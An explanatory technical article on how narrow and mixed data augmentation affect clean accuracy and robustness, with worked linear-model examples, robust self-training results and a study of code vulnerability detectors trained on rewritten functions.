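# Accuracy and robustness in models trained on augmented data: what narrow and mixed augmentation do

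## What augmentation is and what the trade-off means

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, either alongside the originals or in their place. A developer with ten thousand labelled photographs can double the dataset by adding a mirrored copy of each one with the same label. Nobody has to collect or label new photographs, which is often reason enough to use augmentation when the dataset is small.

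The other reason to augment data is to change what the model learns. In ordinary training, a model can use any pattern that predicts the label, relevant or not. Suppose the functions with security holes in some collection of programs often happen to contain a variable called `buf`. A model trained to find such holes can score well by treating the name as evidence, but it will then make mistakes when a programmer picks a different name. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives perhaps the simplest explanation of this kind of fragility, which is that nothing in ordinary training requires the model to be robust. Augmentation can add that requirement. Once the developer has renamed the variable at random in enough copies, the name no longer predicts the label, and the model has to use other patterns. Google's *Improving Deep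 Learning Performance with AutoAugment* (2018) describes this as teaching a network invariances, meaning the changes that should make no difference to its output.

The problem persists despite much progress. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the five best models they tested got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they also had to get every repeat and every closely related question right.

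Developers can alter data during training or beforehand, which *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) calls "online" and "offline" augmentation. Online augmentation can apply a new random change each time an example comes up, so a model that goes through the data fifty times may train on fifty versions of one photograph. With offline augmentation, the altered copies are fixed before training starts. The share of altered data also varies. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models on datasets with anywhere from none to all of the prompts altered.

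### Changes that keep the right answer, and some that don't

A semantic-preserving transformation is a change to an input that leaves its correct label or meaning the same. Google's example for images is a mirrored picture of a dog, which still shows a dog. For code, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a robustness benchmark for models that write programs, turns a for-loop into the equivalent while-loop, or renames a variable from `s` to `lines` throughout, without changing what the program does. For text, Liu and colleagues give the example of a programming request containing "return the sorted list", which someone else might phrase as "give back the list in order". Many papers call such changes perturbations. Image researchers also use the term corruptions for changes that degrade the picture, as noise or fog would.

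Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. A mirrored dog is still a dog, but mirroring turns the letter "b" into a "d", and a half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, as *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) points out, following a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. A developer who mirrored the training images for a character reader and kept the labels would train it on some wrong labels.

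Bugs in rewriting tools make code less safe to augment than it seems, even though one can state exactly what a rewrite has to preserve. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) checked by hand samples of the output from 39 published transformations, all supposedly semantic-preserving. Twenty-three of the transformations changed what the code did. In one case, the tool moved the declaration of a counter `i` inside a loop, which broke the program because a later loop still used `i`.

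In ordinary language, there is often no guarantee that a change keeps the label. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an automatic synonym swap turns "string", in the programmer's sense of a run of characters, into "chain". *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey of text augmentation, therefore treats label preservation as a matter of degree and uses "safety" to mean the probability that a change keeps the label. Unsafe changes attach wrong labels to inputs during training, and they make a good model look fragile during testing because its correct answers to the changed questions count as errors.

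### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the score on the unaltered test set. Robustness is how well performance holds when the test inputs change. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, call robustness an overloaded term and a relative measure. A robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which transformations the tester used and how they combined the results.

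Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the main quantities as formulas. Let $f$ be a classifier, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source of the test examples, each an input $x$ with its label $y$, and let $C$ be a set of transformations. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

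$$\text{average-case robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

The average-case formula amounts to drawing a transformation at random, applying it to the test inputs, counting the right answers, and averaging over many draws. Worst-case robustness is stricter. It counts an input only if the model stays right under the most harmful change within some limit. For images the change is usually a small quantity $\delta$ added to the pixels, and the limit is a budget $b$ on its size. An attacker normally picks a separate $\delta$ for each image, which gives

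$$\text{worst-case robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le b\big)$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ is a way of measuring size, for instance the largest change to any single pixel.

Prompts and programs have no such smooth budget. Wang and colleagues instead make $s$ randomly altered versions of each prompt, and count the prompt as solved only if the model solves all $s$. This worst-case score falls as $s$ grows. A model that gets each altered prompt right 90% of the time, independently, has an average-case score of 90%, but its worst-case score is 59% with five versions per prompt and 35% with ten, which is the number *CodeFort* (2024), a study of robust training for code models, uses. Real errors cluster on the hard prompts, so the score would fall less in practice, but worst-case scores with different values of $s$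 are still not comparable.

A transformation is seen if the developer used that kind of change in training, and held-out if the developer kept it back for testing. The test photographs themselves are new to the model in either case. Hendrycks and Dietterich built their image benchmark around held-out changes, so they discourage training on its corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. For example, they allow cropping in training, although it overlaps with the sideways shifts in one of their tests. Held-out changes also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. When a model is tested on one kind of blur, training on another kind is much closer to the test than training on rotations, but the test blur counts as held-out in both cases.

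Finally, relative degradation expresses the loss as a fraction of the same model's clean score:

$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{score under transformation}}{\text{clean score}}$$

A value of 0 means no loss and 1 means complete failure. The value is negative if the model does better on the altered inputs. Liu and colleagues compute it from the share of programming tasks for which the model's top answer passes the tests. Wang and colleagues' "Robust Drop" is the same fraction but uses the worst-case score instead of the ordinary one.

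### The train-by-test matrix

Finding out whether training on one transformation protects against others requires training several models and testing each on every transformation and on clean data. The results fit naturally in a train-by-test matrix, with one row per training transformation, one column per test transformation, and a column for clean data. The figures below are invented and represent the accuracy, in per cent, of one image classifier after three kinds of augmentation.

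| Trained on (invented data) | Clean | Blur | Small rotations | Darkening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 78 | 74 | 61 | 58 |
| Small rotations | 83 | 55 | 79 | 65 |
| Darkening | 80 | 63 | 60 | 77 |

Suppose also that the same classifier, trained with no augmentation, scores 80 on clean images, 55 on blurred ones, 60 on rotated ones and 65 on darkened ones. Most of the table can only be interpreted by comparison with these baseline scores.

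The clean column shows the score most people would quote for each model. The diagonal shows the scores on seen transformations (74, 79, and 77), all far above the baseline. A developer who looked only at these cells would choose the rotation-trained model, which has the best clean and diagonal scores, and might well call it robust.

The six cells off the diagonal hold the scores on held-out transformations. The rotation-trained model scored 55 on blurred images and 65 on dark ones, the same as the classifier trained without augmentation. The darkening-trained model improved on blurred images, from 55 to 63, but the blur-trained model got worse on dark images, from 65 to 58. That 58 is a loss even though it is higher than the unchanged 55 on blurred images, because each score has to be compared with the baseline for its own column.

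Relative degradation can mislead when models have different clean scores. On blurred images, it is (80 − 55)/80, or 0.31, for the unaugmented classifier and (83 − 55)/83, or 0.34, for the rotation-trained model. The rotation-trained model looks more fragile only because its clean score is higher; both models get the same number of blurred images right. Similarly, a drop in clean score can make a model look more robust, so relative degradation is only reliable alongside the raw scores.

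### What "trade-off" can mean

People often use "trade-off between accuracy and robustness" to mean that increasing robustness lowers clean accuracy. In the invented table, the blur-trained model fits this description because it gains 19 points on blurred images and loses 2 on clean ones. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use the word in this sense for adversarial training, which means training on the perturbations that are worst for the current model within a set limit. Supporting such a claim requires comparing the model's clean accuracy with that of a model trained the same way but without the augmentation.

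A different claim is that narrow training, on a single kind of change, raises clean accuracy but does not protect against other changes, as with the rotation-trained model. This is not strictly a trade-off, since one score rises and the others stay the same. The harm comes when a developer takes the higher clean score as a sign of general robustness. Models can also fail to carry their protection over to new changes, as code models do when they overfit to the transformations in their training data, without gaining accuracy on clean data.

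The trade-off may also be between transformations, so that gaining robustness to one reduces robustness to another, as happened with the blur-trained model on dark images. Yin and colleagues describe such trade-offs among image corruptions, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes similar ones in adversarial training. This is a stronger claim than saying that robustness to one transformation doesn't carry over to another. To support it, the held-out score has to fall below the baseline, not just match it.

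### Three ways of mixing

If training on one kind of change protects a model against only a narrow range of changes, an obvious response is to train on several kinds. But researchers use "mixing" to refer to different procedures, and a result for one may not hold for another.

In pooled augmentation, each training example gets one transformation, drawn from a set. Some photographs are blurred, some rotated and some darkened, but none is both blurred and darkened. Liu and colleagues did this with prompts, altering each with one of nine methods, which ranged from typing errors to a change of tense. If the number of examples is fixed, pooling leaves fewer for each transformation. With three transformations in equal parts, each gets a third of the examples that a narrowly trained model would get for its one transformation.

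Composed augmentation applies several transformations to the same example, so that a photograph may be rotated, blurred and dark at once. *CodeFort* applies at most two perturbations to a piece of code. RandAugment, an image method that *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2021) describes, picks a given number of operations at random from a fixed list. Some methods overlay the results instead, blending several altered versions of one photograph into a single image. In all these variants the label is supposed to survive everything that happens to the input. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) puts that assumption as an equation,

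$$y\big(h_L \circ \dots \circ h_1(x)\big) = y(x)$$

where $h_1$ to $h_L$ are the transformations in the order of use and $y(\cdot)$ is the correct label. The same paper remarks that many real augmentation schemes violate it. With images the usual failure is a picture of nothing recognisable: a plane rarely turns into a car, but it may well turn into a smear. Small risks add up along the chain. If each of three changes keeps the label 95% of the time, independently, the stack keeps it only 86% of the time.

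Interpolation, or mixup, combines two different examples and also combines their labels. Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the new example is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixing a dog image with a cat image produces a double exposure labeled 70% dog and 30% cat. This does not preserve the meaning of the original images, so *WeMix* (2020) separates "label-mixing" from "label-preserving" augmentation. Mixing also requires inputs that can be averaged. Pixels are already numbers, but Hort and colleagues note that code must be converted to a numerical representation before it can be interpolated.

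The way of mixing also affects what a matrix can show. A model trained on a pool of blur, rotation and darkening would add a fourth row to the invented table, and every altered column in that row would be a seen transformation. High scores across the row would not measure how well the model handles a fourth kind of change. To test that, the developer has to leave one transformation out of the pool and test on it, ideally repeating this with each transformation in turn. For a model trained only by interpolation, all three columns are held out, because none of the table's transformations occurred in its training.

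## A linear model that one augmentation improves on clean data and harms elsewhere

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with three weights to explain how correctly labelled extra data can make predictions worse. With different numbers, the same model shows how one augmentation can lower the error on clean data and raise it on shifted data.

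### The worked example

The model predicts a number from three inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The true weights are (4, 0, 4), so the correct label is

$$y = 4x_1 + 0x_2 + 4x_3$$

and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The training data consist of a single example, the input (0, 0, 1) with label 4.

This example fixes the third weight at 4 and leaves the other two open, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero in it. Among all the weights that fit, the training method selects those with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0, 0, 4). One reason to use this "minimum-norm" rule is that gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same answer in linear regression. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) also describes such solutions as natural limits of modern learning algorithms.

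The developer now adds the altered copy (1, 1, 0). Its correct label is 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 4, the same as before. The model fits the copy only if its first two weights sum to 4. The pairs (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) all do, with sums of squares of 16, 10 and 8, and 8 is the smallest possible. The new weights are (2, 2, 4). The first weight has moved halfway to its true value, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together in the copy, the training data can't show which of them matters, and the minimum-norm rule gives them equal weights.

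Suppose that in clean data the inputs average zero and vary independently, with variance $\lambda_1 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ for $x_2$. For learned weights $\hat\theta$, the expected squared error is

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1 - 4)^2 + \lambda_2\hat\theta_2^2$$

The third weight is always right, so it adds nothing to the error. On clean data, the error is 16 without the augmented copy and 4 + 0.04 = 4.04 with it, a reduction of about three quarters.

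The shift multiplies $x_2$ by 50, which raises its variance from 0.01 to 25. This transformation is held out, and it preserves semantics because $x_2$ has no effect on the label. The unaugmented model ignores $x_2$, so its error is still 16. The augmented model's error is 4 + 100 = 104.

Individual predictions show the same thing. For inputs with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, the right answer is 4 and the unaugmented model always predicts 0. When $x_2$ is 0.1 or −0.1, the augmented model predicts 2.2 or 1.8, both closer to 4. After the shift, $x_2$ is 5 or −5, and the augmented model predicts 12 or −8. The squared errors of these two predictions are 64 and 144, which average 104.

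The copy (1, −1, 0) also has label 4, and adding it alone does exactly the same harm. The first weight minus the second must then equal 4, so the rule picks (2, −2, 4), and the minus sign makes no difference once the errors are squared. With both copies, the first two weights must have a sum of 4 and a difference of 4, so they must be 4 and 0.

| Training data | Learned weights | Clean error | Error after the shift |
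|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | (0, 0, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Original and (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 4) | 4.04 | 104 |
| Original and (1, −1, 0) | (2, −2, 4) | 4.04 | 104 |
| Original and both copies | (4, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 |

Training on one copy doesn't improve the prediction for the other. The model trained on (1, 1, 0) predicts 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, −1, 0), the same as the unaugmented model.

### Too few constraints on the weights

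The harm comes from having too few constraints. Determining three weights takes three independent constraints, but the original example and one copy supply only two, so any weights of the form (2 + t, 2 − t, 4) fit the training data perfectly. The minimum-norm rule sets t to 0 without any information about which inputs will vary at test time. The resulting mistake in the weights has little effect on clean data because $x_2$ hardly varies there.

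The number of copies matters less than what they change. The copy (1, 0, 0), which also has label 4, would have set the first weight correctly by itself. The copy (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the right label too, but it adds nothing to the original and (1, 1, 0) because it is their average, so any weights that fit both also fit it. For the same reason, adding mixup examples cannot change a minimum-norm linear model that already fits its data exactly.

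Two copies are enough here only because two weights were open. Suppose instead that the model has many irrelevant inputs, that each copy raises $x_1$ together with a different one of them, and that the shift multiplies all of them by 50. With $k$ copies, the first weight comes out as $4k/(k+1)$ and each irrelevant input in the copies gets a weight of $4/(k+1)$, so the error after the shift is

$$\frac{16(1 + 25k)}{(k+1)^2}$$

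With one copy, the shifted error is 104, as before. With two, it is 91, although the clean error drops to 1.8. Getting the shifted error below 16, the error without augmentation, takes 24 different copies. A developer who tried two or three copies and looked only at the clean error would see steady improvement. Real networks have far more weights than this model, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them a set of transformations will leave unconstrained.

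The example also makes other favourable assumptions. The true relationship is exactly linear, every label is right, and the shift changes the inputs but not the rule that connects them to labels. If a transformation sometimes changes the correct answer, the copies follow a different rule from the originals, and adding more copies may not help. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* analyses a related problem, pooling data from sources with different true weights. In certain cases, the added data always hurt when the signal was weak relative to the noise, but helped when the signal was stronger and the sources were similar enough.

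Mixing augmentations can still help more than using each one alone when they have different effects. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) analyses networks trained with one augmentation that promotes a wider variety of features and another that makes features more robust, and finds that combining them has complementary benefits.

### When correct copies raise the clean error

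Raghunathan and colleagues were explaining a different kind of harm, in which augmentation raises the error on clean data itself. They call this "standard error", in the sense of error on ordinary inputs. They compare the minimum-norm model that fits the original data with the one that also fits the extra data, assuming noiseless labels and a true linear rule. In their three-weight problem, call the true first and second weights $a$ and $b$. The extra point (1, 1, 0) then raises the clean error exactly when

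$$(a - 3b)\,\lambda_2 > (3a - b)\,\lambda_1$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, this condition reduces to $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. In the worked example, the copy therefore raises the error on the shifted data ($\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 25$) but not on the clean data ($\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$). If the clean data had had variances 1 and 25, the copy would have raised the clean error from 16 to 104, which is the case that interested Raghunathan and colleagues.

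Their general result covers any number of weights and extra points. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the clean inputs, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the model learns from the extra data, and $w$ the part it still misses. Then

$$\text{error without} - \text{error with} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of what the model has learned and is never negative, but the second can be negative if the newly learned weights interact badly with the missing ones. In the worked example, $v$ = (2, 2, 0) and $w$ = (2, −2, 0). After the shift, the terms are 104 and −192, so the net loss is 88, which is the rise from 16 to 104.

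Raghunathan and colleagues use this formula to derive several cases in which extra data are safe, meaning that they cannot raise the clean error. Any extra data are safe if the input features have equal variance and are uncorrelated, since the training rule then penalises errors in the weights in the same proportions as the test does. A single extra point is safe if it lies along one of the natural axes of variation (an eigenvector of $\Sigma$), as (1, 0, 0) does. Extra data are also safe if they and the original data together span the whole space, because $w$ is then zero, which is why the two copies worked.

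The other illustration is a curve-fitting problem. The true function is a staircase, equal to 0 just after 0, to 1 just after 1, and so on. Most data points lie at whole numbers, where the staircase agrees with a straight line. The training method fits a smooth curve, a cubic spline, that bends as little as possible. Without augmentation, it produces the straight line, which is slightly wrong between whole numbers but right for most of the data.

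The augmentation shifts each training point a little to the right and keeps its label, which is still correct because each step is flat. But the curve now has to flatten out at every training point, including the last. The smoothest way to continue from there is to stay flat, so the curve stops rising beyond the training data while the staircase keeps climbing. In a version with ten steps and training points at 0 to 4, adding a single copy at 3.5 or 4.5 changed the direction the curve took beyond the training data. Raghunathan and colleagues also construct a family of staircases in which the ratio of the augmented model's error to the unaugmented model's grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

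The harm depends on a shortage of data, and disappears once there are enough examples to determine the weights. Other researchers have proved that some data force a trade-off no matter how many examples there are. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images.

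### Robust self-training

One remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs to keep the augmented model's predictions close to those of a model trained without augmentation. The developer first trains a model on the labelled data without augmentation and uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model on both sets and on perturbed versions of them. In the linear case, the second model must fit the labelled data and give the same output before and after every perturbation. Among the models that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's.

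For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's clean error never exceeds the first model's and equals its own worst-case error under the perturbations. They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and perturbations that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy.

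| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |

Self-training improved both scores for both methods, but it didn't restore the clean accuracy of ordinary training, so the linear guarantee did not fully carry over. Self-training did better with perturbations of up to 2/255 and a smaller network, where clean accuracy was 94.63% with ordinary training, 92.69% with adversarial training and 95.15% with robust self-training. Random rotations and sideways shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1% even without self-training, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. All these gains are for transformations seen in training.

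The worked example gives some reason for caution about held-out transformations. Suppose the seen transformation adds (1, 1, −1) to any input, which turns (0, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0) and never changes a label. If the unlabelled inputs are clean, robust self-training has to find first and second weights that sum to 4 while changing the first model's predictions as little as possible. It puts nearly all of that sum on $x_2$, which hardly varies in clean data, giving weights of about (0.04, 3.96, 4). The clean error is 15.84, just within the guarantee of 16 and much worse than the 4.04 from plain augmentation. The error rises to 408 after the shift. If the unlabelled inputs come from the shifted data instead, the weights are about (3.85, 0.15, 4), with an error of 0.62 after the shift and 0.02 on clean data. The guarantee holds for the distribution that supplied the unlabelled inputs, so a developer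 who expects a particular shift would benefit from collecting unlabelled inputs from the shifted data.

### More recent theory

Augmentation can also do harm by removing useful information. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) study labels that don't change under a transformation such as rotation, in data where some orientations are more common than others. Orientation can then help predict the label even though it doesn't determine it, but a model trained with augmentation can't use it.

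In their linear model, the effect of augmentation on clean error depends on the amount of data. With more examples than weights and no penalty on weight size, unlimited augmentation always lowers the clean error. For $n$ examples, $d$ weights and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error falls from $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to $\sigma^2 d_0/(n-d_0-1)$, where $d_0$ is the number of weights the invariant features need. With $n=100$, $d=50$ and $d_0=10$, it falls from $1.02\sigma^2$ to $0.11\sigma^2$. With more weights than examples, augmentation can raise the clean error, particularly when invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated.

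Lawrence and colleagues also found that augmentation can either improve or worsen performance on the original test data. On ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional shapes that mostly come in standard orientations, training on rotated shapes lowered accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0% but raised accuracy on rotated test shapes from 16.9% to 62.4%. On a set of small molecules, also in standard orientations, rotating the training data roughly halved the error in predicting one electrical property of the unrotated test molecules. They found that orientation helped to predict the category in ModelNet40 but was almost useless for the original molecular tasks they checked.

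Two papers also find mixed effects on clean data. In *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026) derive a formula for the clean error of models that train only their last layer. In their simulations, augmentation could greatly reduce variance, the part of the error that depends on which examples are in the training set, without steadily increasing bias, the systematic part. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) added computer-generated images instead of altered copies, and clean accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. They point out that the gain cannot exceed the gap between the classifier trained on real data alone and the best classifier of its type. In the worked example that limit is 16, and the pair of copies reaches it.

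One theoretical result for shifted data is more favorable, but its assumptions exclude the worked example. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, consider a linear model in which a hidden cause affects both the input and the outcome, so that some features predict the outcome without influencing it. They measure error after an intervention that sets the input independently of the hidden cause. Label-preserving augmentation never raises this error, and lowers it only if it perturbs the misleading features. The theorem assumes unlimited data, which leaves no weights for a minimum-norm rule to determine. It also assumes that the intervention keeps the overall spread of the inputs the same, whereas multiplying $x_2$ by 50 changes it.

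Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove an upper bound on error under a general distribution shift. The bound tightens as the altered copies cover a wider neighbourhood around each original, and in their experiments augmentations that left this neighbourhood empty rarely improved robustness across different kinds of shift. The bound also includes the distance between the training and test distributions, which augmentation does not reduce, so the guarantee is weak when the shift is large. Covering a full neighbourhood also requires every small change to preserve the label. That is plausible for an image classifier, but in the worked example even a small change to $x_1$ alone changes the correct answer.

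## Vulnerability detectors trained on rewritten code

In the worked example, training on one altered copy did not improve the prediction on the other. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) looked for the same failure in neural networks that search source code for vulnerabilities. They rewrote the training code in one way and the test code in another, without adding or removing any vulnerabilities. On average, the detectors did slightly worse than detectors trained on the original code.

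Researchers already knew that training a model on one kind of rewrite helps it handle the same rewrite, and Risse and Böhme mention several studies in which it also helped with a similar one. For instance, Henkel and colleagues trained on variable names chosen by a gradient-based search, then tested on random names. But both changes are renamings, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help with a different kind of change, such as an inserted comment.

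### Six detectors and eleven rewrites

Each detector reads the text of a single function and estimates the probability that it contains a vulnerability. Risse and Böhme used six transformers, the type of network behind today's language models: UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBart. Five of them were on the public leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a widely used set of benchmarks for code models, where UniXcoder ranked first and CoTexT second. The models' developers had pre-trained them on between 2.3 million and 680 million pieces of code. Risse and Böhme then trained each model for ten epochs (passes through the data) on functions labelled as vulnerable or not.

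Those functions came from two datasets. Devign, which is part of CodeXGLUE, has about 26,400 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. These classes are balanced enough for accuracy to be a sensible measure. In VulDeePecker, only 28.7% of the samples are vulnerable, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 71% of the time. Risse and Böhme therefore used the F1 score for VulDeePecker, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags). They also had to clean VulDeePecker, because some vulnerable functions had a comment above them containing the word "bad", which a detector could have learned to look for instead of analysing the code.

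They wrote ten semantic-preserving transformations and added an eleventh that draws from the other ten.

| Type | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Renaming | Give all parameters random names; rename the function |
| Reordering | Change the order of the parameters; move the function's code into a separate function |
| Insertion | Add code that never runs; a comment; white space; an extra void function and a call to it; code from the training set as a comment |
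| Removal | Delete all comments |
| Random | Apply one of the ten rewrites above, drawn separately for each function |

Risse and Böhme augmented the training data by rewriting every function and using the results in place of the originals. To check that the rewritten code looked natural, they measured how well a simple statistical model of ordinary code could predict it. Of the rewrites, only renaming the parameters made the code harder to predict.

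### Algorithm 1, step by step

Risse and Böhme's Algorithm 1 takes a training set, a test set, a performance measure and a list of $N$ rewrites $t_1, \dots, t_N$.

1. Train a model on the original training set and score it on the original test set. This score is the baseline.
2. Apply a rewrite $t_k$ to every test function and score the same model again.
3. Apply $t_k$ to every training function too, train a new model on the result, and score it on the test set from step 2.
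4. Score the new model on test sets made with each of the other rewrites $t_j$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every rewrite, and average the changes from the baseline.

Write $S(A, B)$ for the score of a model trained on $A$ and tested on $B$, and $\text{Tr}_k$ and $\text{Te}_k$ for the training and test sets after rewrite $t_k$. The three averages are

$$\text{test only} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big[S(\text{Tr}, \text{Te}_k) - S(\text{Tr}, \text{Te})\big]$$

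$$\text{same rewrite} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big[S(\text{Tr}_k, \text{Te}_k) - S(\text{Tr}, \text{Te})\big]$$

$$\text{different rewrite} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}\big[S(\text{Tr}_k, \text{Te}_j) - S(\text{Tr}, \text{Te})\big]$$

These averages summarise a train-by-test matrix. The first covers the row for the unaugmented model, the second covers the diagonal, and the third covers the off-diagonal cells, of which eleven rewrites give 110 for each detector and dataset. A few of those cells are not fully held-out, because the random rewrite applies each of the other ten to about a tenth of the training functions. All three averages use the unaugmented model's clean score as their baseline, and none uses the augmented models' own clean scores, $S(\text{Tr}_k, \text{Te})$.

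Risse and Böhme diagnose overfitting when the same-rewrite result is much better than the different-rewrite result.

### Training on the same rewrite or a different one

The six detectors had an average clean accuracy of 0.657 on Devign. Rewriting only the test code lowered it by 0.025. The loss was 0.007 when the training code had the same rewrite and 0.032 when it had a different one. The F1 scores on VulDeePecker followed the same pattern, with losses of 0.043, 0.008 and 0.059.

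| Change from clean baseline | Devign accuracy: test only | Same rewrite | Different rewrite | VulDeePecker F1: test only | Same rewrite | Different rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −0.043 | −0.011 | −0.050 | −0.028 | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| CoTexT | −0.022 | −0.014 | −0.030 | −0.006 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| GraphCodeBERT | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.021 | −0.093 | −0.006 | −0.091 |
| CodeBERT | −0.034 | 0.000 | −0.040 | −0.045 | −0.007 | −0.082 |
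| VulBERTa | −0.017 | −0.004 | −0.025 | −0.082 | −0.009 | −0.073 |
| PLBart | −0.021 | −0.007 | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.007 | −0.035 |
| Average | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.032 | −0.043 | −0.008 | −0.059 |

Risse and Böhme also express the extra loss from mismatched training as a percentage, 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. Such a figure is the average of the six detectors' percentage increases in loss. Averaging the losses first and then calculating the increase gives smaller numbers, 28% and 37%, because averaging percentages gives the most weight to detectors that had lost the least to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker, for example, grew by 233%, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. Averaging the percentage increases in the table gives the reported 30.2% for Devign, but about 91% for VulDeePecker instead of 77.5%, a gap too large for rounding to explain. The raw losses are therefore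 a safer guide than the percentages.

The losses are small. On Devign's test set of about 2,700 functions, the average detector classified about 68 fewer functions correctly when the test code was rewritten. Mismatched training, in which the detector had learned from a different rewrite, lowered the total by another 19. All six detectors lost more accuracy on Devign with mismatched training than with no training on rewritten code, but GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less on VulDeePecker. The evidence that training on one rewrite failed to protect against others is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made detectors worse on them.

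The loss of accuracy also varied widely by type of rewrite, which the averages don't show. Adding white space, deleting comments and renaming parameters or functions lowered the accuracy of detectors trained without augmentation by about one point or less. Reordering parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector. Inserting code from the training set as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points, and adding a void function by 1.8 to 18.1. Testing a detector only on renamed code would miss these larger losses.

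### Training on a pool of rewrites

Risse and Böhme also tried pooled augmentation with one of ten rewrites left out. They applied a random rewrite from the other nine to each training function and the left-out rewrite to every test function. They repeated this, leaving out each of the ten rewrites in turn.

On Devign, training on the pool of rewrites restored part of the lost accuracy for all six detectors. Their scores, which Risse and Böhme show only as box plots, fell between those from training on a single different rewrite and those from training on the test rewrite. This conflicts with their broader conclusion that augmentation helps only against the specific rewrites used in training.

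They had expected a partial recovery because some of the rewrites resemble each other. For example, when the test rewrite inserts a comment, the pool still contains functions with training code pasted in as a comment. A model that has learned to handle one kind of comment may well handle the other. On this view, the pool helps by making it more likely that training includes a rewrite similar to the one used in the test.

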